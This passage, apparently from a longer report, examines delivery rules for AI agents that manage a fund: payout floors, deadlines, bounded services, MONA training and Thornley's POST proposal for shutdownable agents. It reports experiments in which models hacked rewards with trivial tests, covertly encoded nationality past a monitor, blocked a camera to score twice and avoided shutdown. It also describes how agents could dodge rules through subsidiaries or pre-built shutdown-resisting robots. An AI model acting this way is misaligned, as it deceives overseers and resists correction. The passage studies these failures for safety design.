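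Other tests involve groups of models sharing a resource, often in a simulation called GovSim. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version with a pool of up to 100 units that lasts at most twelve rounds. In each round, every agent takes any amount it chooses, and the remainder doubles, up to the limit of 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5. A group can take 50 units a round indefinitely. With a known final round, the best plan follows the turnpike pattern, in which the group takes 50 units in each of the first eleven rounds and all 100 in the twelfth.

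Knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee that a group acts on it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) asked six models to choose between taking the most now and a sustainable strategy with a higher total, and each chose correctly 92% to 96% of the time. But when a leader had more power than the other agents, it could ruin the shared pool by taking too much, however well the others reasoned. Differences in how much leaders took accounted for 86% of the variation in survival time, though that figure is rough because there were only six models. Results were better when the agents had equal power, and only o4-mini failed to last all twelve rounds.

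In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), letting agents write and enforce their own rules raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when there was enough for everyone. When the harvest could not feed all five agents, the advantage disappeared, because the agents drafted laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. On a similar task in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language models used up a shared supply of apples in under 250 steps, while groups of people kept theirs going for 1,000 steps even though their apples regrew more slowly.

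In nearly all these failures, the agent takes too much too soon, which is the opposite of investing forever. The tests also reward agents for their own harvest, so they provide little evidence about how a model would manage a fund for somebody else. Still, they are a reason not to rely on a discount rate, satiation level or end date that exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions, particularly if nobody monitors the model after the first few dozen steps.

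## Deadlines, payout floors and limited tasks

Unlike a discount rate or a ceiling on benefits, a constraint rules out some plans without changing how the agent scores them, so it can force the agent to deliver even when waiting scores higher. Such an agent will look for the permitted plan that scores highest on its own objective. Most of the examples below use the 100-unit fund with 5% growth, a 3% discount rate and benefits proportional to the money, because an unconstrained agent would never deliver anything under those conditions.

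### A fixed sum or a share of the fund

A payout floor is a minimum amount the agent must deliver in each period. The principal could require a fixed 2 units a year, or 2% of the fund each year. Both start at 2 units, but a fund that pays out 2% still grows by 3% a year, so its payments grow at the same rate.

| Year | Fixed sum: yearly payment | Fixed sum: fund | 2% share: yearly payment | 2% share: fund |
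|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 25 | 2 | 249 | 4.2 | 212 |
| 50 | 2 | 771 | 9.0 | 448 |
| 100 | 2 | 8,945 | 40.2 | 2,009 |

Under either rule the agent pays exactly the minimum, because by its objective every further unit does more good if it stays invested. Researchers still dispute whether foundations also treat their legal minimum as a maximum.

The fixed sum becomes a token payment. After a century it is 0.02% of the fund, and at a 3% discount rate the payments, continued forever, are worth only 67 units, less than the 100 units that the principal could have had on the first day. The fixed sum does protect her in bad years. If the fund's growth dropped to 1%, she would still receive 2 units a year until the money ran out after 69 years, whereas a 2% share would never run out but would shrink by 1% a year. Requiring the larger of the two payments protects her against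 both token payments and early shrinkage, though the fund can then run out.

The floor reduces the total value for a principal who would otherwise have received the whole fund in year 50. At a 3% discount rate, that single delivery is worth 272 units. With a 2% share, the payments until year 50 are worth 100 units and the remaining fund another 100, about a quarter less in total. In return, she receives an income during the fifty years, which she keeps even if the agent never makes the final delivery.

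An agent can comply with a payout rule and still do the principal little good. It can shrink a required share by moving assets where the rule doesn't count them, or by holding investments whose official value lags behind their selling price. A fixed sum loses value as prices rise, even if the agent does nothing. At 3% inflation, 2 units will buy after a century what 0.1 units buy today. Under either rule, the agent can also pay the principal and then take money back by charging her a management fee.

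### Deadlines

A deadline can create a best plan where there was none. In Hordijk's example of slow work, the agent chooses $b$, its chance in each period of finishing with a good result worth 2. Its chance of finishing with a poor result worth 1 is $b^2$. Without a deadline, the agent always does better by lowering $b$, because that makes a poor result less likely relative to a good one. If unfinished work is worth nothing after ten periods, the best plan is worth 1.83 on average. The agent starts carefully, with $b$ at about 0.11, and takes larger risks as time runs out. It has a 12% chance of reaching the last period with the job unfinished. In that case it sets $b$ at 0.62, which makes finishing certain but leaves a 38% chance of a poor result.

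A one-period deadline would reduce the plan's value to 1.62, while extending the deadline beyond ten periods could add at most 0.17. The deadline therefore doesn't have to be exactly right, as long as it isn't very short.

A rule that compares quality with delay can be gentler than a fixed cut-off. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a component that decides when a language model has reasoned enough to act. The component earns nothing for waiting. When it stops, it earns a reward if the model's action matches the one that the full reasoning would have produced, and each checkpoint of delay multiplies that reward by $\gamma$. If the chance of a match is $\rho_1$ at checkpoint $t_1$ and $\rho_2$ at a later checkpoint $t_2$, the later stop is at least as good if and only if

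$$\frac{\ln\rho_2-\ln\rho_1}{t_2-t_1}\ \ge\ -\ln\gamma.$$

This is Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for waiting, applied to reasoning. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the chance of a match is 70% at checkpoint 2, 85% at checkpoint 4 and 90% at checkpoint 8. Waiting from checkpoint 2 to 4 is worthwhile, but waiting from 4 to 8 is not. A deadline at checkpoint 2 would lose about 9% of the achievable value. The waiting ends here because a probability can't rise above 100%, whereas the manager of the 100-unit fund would never stop waiting under the same rule.

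Extensions are sometimes worth granting. Suppose the fund is due in year 20, but selling the assets that year would bring in 20% less than they are worth, and the problem will pass in two years. The principal would get 217 units on time or 300 units in year 22, which is 30% more even after discounting. But an agent whose objective always favours delay can find a reason for every extension, and some of its reasons will be good. The principal can allow extensions and still limit the total delay by making each one at most half as long as the period before it. After an initial 20 years, the agent could get 10 more, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, but never go beyond year 40.

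The deadline must also specify how much is due. If the rule says only to deliver by year 20, the agent can hand over 1 unit and keep the other 271, and growth will replace the missing unit in 27 days. If the rule requires the whole fund, the agent gains by moving assets out of the fund in year 19. The same problem arises with work whose quality is hard to measure. If an agent's objective counts only whether it submits a report by Friday, the agent has no reason to submit anything better than the worst report its principal would accept.

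### Tasks that end

A designer can give an AI only small jobs instead of setting a deadline for an agent with an open-ended goal. Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He described advanced AI as a collection of services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", whereas many writers then pictured a single agent pursuing a goal into the indefinite future. A translation system needs broad knowledge of the world, but it has no use for money or for continuing to run after it has translated the document. However intelligent such a service was, gathering resources would make it worse at its job, and optimizing it more strongly would usually reduce the resources it used.

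A designer could divide the management of the fund among three services. One would choose this year's investments, another would find people in need, and a third would transfer money to them. Each would finish within a day, so none could gain by postponing its task until next year.

This guarantees that each task ends, but somebody still has to order the transfers. A manager who runs the investment service every January and never runs the transfer service will keep accumulating indefinitely, even though each task lasts only a day. Drexler notes in his report that organisations or AI agents that employ such services may eagerly pursue resources even though the services don't. Dividing the work therefore helps only if the person who orders the tasks wants the benefits delivered. It also worsens results when a job is hard to divide, because a service that plans only one day ahead will miss plans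 that take ten years to produce a return.

Developers have since built systems that are less specialised than the services in Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that the specialised services would depend on a few firms with the best general-purpose models. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler kept his central proposal to understand advanced AI through the structure of systems built from many parts. Calling a general model for a small task limits the purpose of that call, but the model can still make longer plans.

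### Short horizons with human approval

Designers can also limit how far ahead training teaches an agent to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method with the full name Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of the sum of its future rewards, the agent at step $i$ maximises only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $r^A$ is a human or automated overseer's estimate of how much that action improves future prospects. The agent can still take steps towards a distant goal, but only because the overseer thinks they are useful.

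The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together produce a high score that the designer did not intend. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in three settings.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

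The same model also judged invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The designers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances doubtfully. The monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

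The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) includes figures from the original project's neural-network version that show how large the difference was.

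| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval from the best trained model | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from Heath's own small experiments, in which a trained model replaced the ideal overseer. That agent never cheated but usually failed to deliver. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, and the best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Still, a principal who checked only for misconduct would have found no problem with the agent.

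MONA moves the decision about how long to wait from the agent to its overseer. A MONA fund manager has no reason of its own to build up money for next year, but it will invest every year if the overseer approves of that. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future value of a best policy, the trained agent performs as well as that policy. Their theorem doesn't help when no best policy exists, as with the button that delivers $1-1/2^t$ units. There, an overseer might score each action by the best result that could still follow it. Waiting then always scores 1 and pressing always scores less, so the agent never presses. The overseer has made the same one-step error as the original agent. She could avoid it by setting a deadline, such as time 10, and approving no waiting from then on.

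An agent trained with MONA can still cheat within a single step, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, and it still gains by impressing its overseer. It also can't learn a brilliant plan that nobody understands, such as move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on 2025 systems for reasons like this. Looking moderately further ahead can also make results worse. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

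### Agents that don't pay to avoid shutdown

If an agent doesn't deliver, its principal may want to switch it off and take the fund back. An agent that expects to do more good by continuing has a reason to prevent that. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a way to remove that reason without first giving the agent the right goals.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from its start to its shutdown. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but lacks preferences between trajectories of different lengths, meaning that it chooses between them at random. Similarly, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose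 mint with chips over plain mint. A POST agent treats trajectories of different lengths like pistachio and mint, except that no improvement to either, however large, would make it prefer one.

A deployed agent can rarely choose its exact lifespan, but it can make some lifespans more likely than others. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between lifespans won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who chooses between ice cream flavours at random wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a draw among them. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it.

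| | Chance of a second step | Paperclips if it stops after step 1 | Paperclips if it stops after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist shutdown | 90% | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and only 1.2 if it doesn't. The POST agent compares the options separately at each length. Resisting uses up a paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows shutdown.

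That comparison can't settle whether to invest, since investing is worse for short lives and better for long ones. Thornley therefore adds conditions under which the agent sums its utilities across the possible lengths, without weighting them by how likely its action makes each length. Suppose it can earn its user \$1 now or \$3 at the next step. Taking the \$1 yields 1 at both lengths, for a total of 2. Investing yields 0 at the short length and 3 at the long one, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

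#### Losing a reason to hurry

The agent still invests even if it has a 99% chance of being shut down before the \$3 arrives. Investing is then worth 3 cents on average, compared with \$1 for taking the money now. So an agent that ignores the odds of shutdown loses a reason to deliver early.

Designers can restore some of that reason. Thornley explains that they can weight the lengths during training so that the agent acts as if shutdown had whatever fixed probabilities they choose. In the example, the agent takes the \$1 if the short life counts for more than twice as much as the long one. But the weights don't adjust when the real probabilities of shutdown change.

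This example uses the fund and the earlier benefit with a ceiling, $1-100/W$. Shutdown is the only hazard, and there is no other discounting. A POST agent whose weights correspond to a 1% yearly chance of shutdown delivers in year 36. If the real chance is 6%, an ordinary agent that knows this delivers in year 12, for an expected benefit of 0.22. The POST agent still waits until year 36. It has a 12% chance of surviving that long, and its expected benefit is 0.10.

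The fixed weights also have an advantage. Unlike an ordinary agent, the POST agent doesn't gain a reason to wait longer when it makes itself harder to shut down. It can still hurry for reasons unrelated to shutdown, such as the risk of theft, market losses or its principal's death.

The weights work like a discount rate, so if benefits are proportional to the money, an agent with weights for a 3% yearly chance of shutdown never delivers them on its own. Thornley's proposal does guarantee that the agent won't spend resources to stop people from ending the wait.

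#### What this costs

An agent that ignores the odds of shutdown can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, honest work earns \$1 and then almost certainly another \$100, while theft earns \$2 and almost certainly gets the agent shut down. The agent steals because theft earns \$1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Its user can expect about \$3 instead of \$100. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law, which they could not do with an agent that resisted shutdown.

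*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that solutions of this kind greatly reduce performance, and that developers need better evidence of shutdown resistance before deciding whether to accept that loss. It discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen language models that asking for the next maths problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply cut this rate to 2% or less in the OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Unclear instructions therefore probably account for much of the resistance, and such cases need clearer wording more than a new theory of preference.

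### Withdrawal on demand

A principal who can withdraw her money at any time doesn't have to choose a discount rate or a payout date in advance. This suits someone who can't predict her needs, and it lets the agent keep investing for as long as she is content to wait.

The agent's objective may count a beneficiary's early withdrawal as a loss, just as it would a payout on a fixed date. The agent can formally respect her right to withdraw and still make it useless by choosing investments that take years to sell, demanding long notice, or never telling her how much she has. It can also talk her out of withdrawing with arguments that are correct given its own discount rate.

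Combining this right with Thornley's proposal would solve part of the problem. If a full withdrawal shuts the agent down and pays the whole fund to the principal, a POST agent may invest until the day she asks, but it won't spend anything to delay her request. It could still obstruct her by accident. Thornley imagines a paperclip agent that happens to build its factory on top of its shutdown button, and a fund manager could buy an asset that nobody can sell quickly because it pays well. The combination also doesn't protect partial withdrawals, since they don't shut the agent down and it can have ordinary preferences about them.

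Keeping money available usually lowers the return. If it reduces growth from 5% to 4%, the fund holds 223 units after twenty years instead of 272, and 739 after fifty instead of 1,218. A fund with many principals also risks a run. Suppose a hundred people may each withdraw 1 unit, but a hurried sale of everything would raise only 80. The first 80 to ask are paid in full and the last 20 get nothing, so even people who would rather stay invested have a reason to ask early. Paying each person only what her own share can sell for weakens that incentive, but then she doesn't know in advance how much she will get.

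The right does little for people who can't use it, such as small children or people who don't know that the fund exists. It also fails if the principal, like the agent, concludes every year that it would be better to wait another year. A payout floor that applies unless the principal declines it would cover both cases.

### Making a token delivery fail the test

All these rules depend on what counts as a benefit. An agent that maximises growth subject to a delivery rule will supply whatever the rule measures and keep the rest.

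*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) gives a small example from the training of a language agent. The first version of its reward favored answers that were correct, thorough and brief, but seldom rewarded anticipation and never rewarded the timing of tool use. The trained agent did what was rewarded and neglected the rest. The developers say that the optimizer "neither broke nor hacked" the reward, and they dealt with the problem by rewarding anticipation more, and in more kinds of task. They could do that because they knew what was missing, whereas a principal who receives 2 units a year may not know what she could have received.

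Some token deliveries are easy to exclude. The rule can count only money that the principal is free to spend, after subtracting fees and anything she has to return. A certificate for shares in the fund would then not count. Services such as advice or medical care are harder to judge, because the principal has to say whether they helped and the agent can influence what she says.

The MONA experiments show a danger in basing approval on results checked after the fact. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the loan summaries on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the model again learned to covertly include nationality. Approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer beforehand, but an overseer who never looks at outcomes can't tell a real benefit from a token one. MONA's two-part reward suggests a compromise in which the immediate reward counts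 what the principal received at this step, and the overseer's forecast covers investments that have yet to pay off. A manager that invests for decades would then depend on forecasts for nearly all its reward, which is a reason to combine this design with a payout floor.

### Successors and subagents

If a rule binds only the agent, the agent can avoid it by transferring the fund to someone else. A manager who must pay out 2% of a fund each year could move 99% of it to a subsidiary with no such duty, then pay out 2% of what remains. The duty therefore has to bind whoever holds the money.

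A deadline should likewise name the holder of the fund on that date as the one who must deliver. If it requires only that the agent or some successor deliver eventually, each manager can leave delivery to the next. This is the unsound trust behind the procrastination paradox.

Thornley considers agents that build other agents. An exact copy of a POST agent would also be a POST agent, and copying is easy. A helper with different preferences would need its own training, which would be harder to do and easier for people to notice, but such helpers are still possible. In one of his examples, an agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown for the agent if a coin lands one way. If the robot is free, the agent builds it, because the agent's average earnings in the longer life rise from \$2.50 to \$3.33 and those in the shorter life stay the same. If the robot costs \$1, the agent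 doesn't build it. Principals would therefore have to ensure that such commitments use up a lot of an agent's resources, and watch for ones that use few.

### Principals alive at different times

A fund that lasts a century serves different generations, and every delivery rule divides the money between them. The table shows the total that each of two generations receives from the 100-unit fund.

| Rule | Years 0 to 50 | Years 50 to 100 |
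|---|---|---|
| 2 units a year | 100 | 100 |
| 2% of the fund a year | 232 | 1,040 |
| 5% of the fund a year | 250 | 250 |
| Whole fund in year 20 | 272 | 0 |
| Whole fund in year 60 | 0 | 2,009 |

A 2% share gives the later generation four times as much as a 5% share does, and the earlier generation loses only 18 units, so 2% looks far better here. But the earlier generation also waits longer for its money. It receives 55 units in the first twenty years, compared with 100 at 5%, and people who die in year 20 never see the increase.

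Rules that depend on someone's consent favour people who are alive now. A right to withdraw the whole fund lets the first generation take everything, and a MONA agent follows the approval of a present-day overseer. The founders could protect later people by dividing the fund at the start. If they reserved half of it for people alive in year 50, that half would have grown to 609 units by then, and the present generation could withdraw only the other 50 units. Someone would have to protect the reserved half for fifty years, even when people with urgent needs made good arguments for spending it.

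Thornley says that conditions like POST could apply wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within some contexts but not between them. If each generation were treated as such a context, the agent would try to serve each one well but would have no preference about which one to serve. Larger benefits for later people would then give it no reason to postpone, but it would also have no reason to help the living first. If it had to give everything either to people alive today or to people alive in fifty years, it would choose at random, so the founders would still have to decide how much each generation gets.
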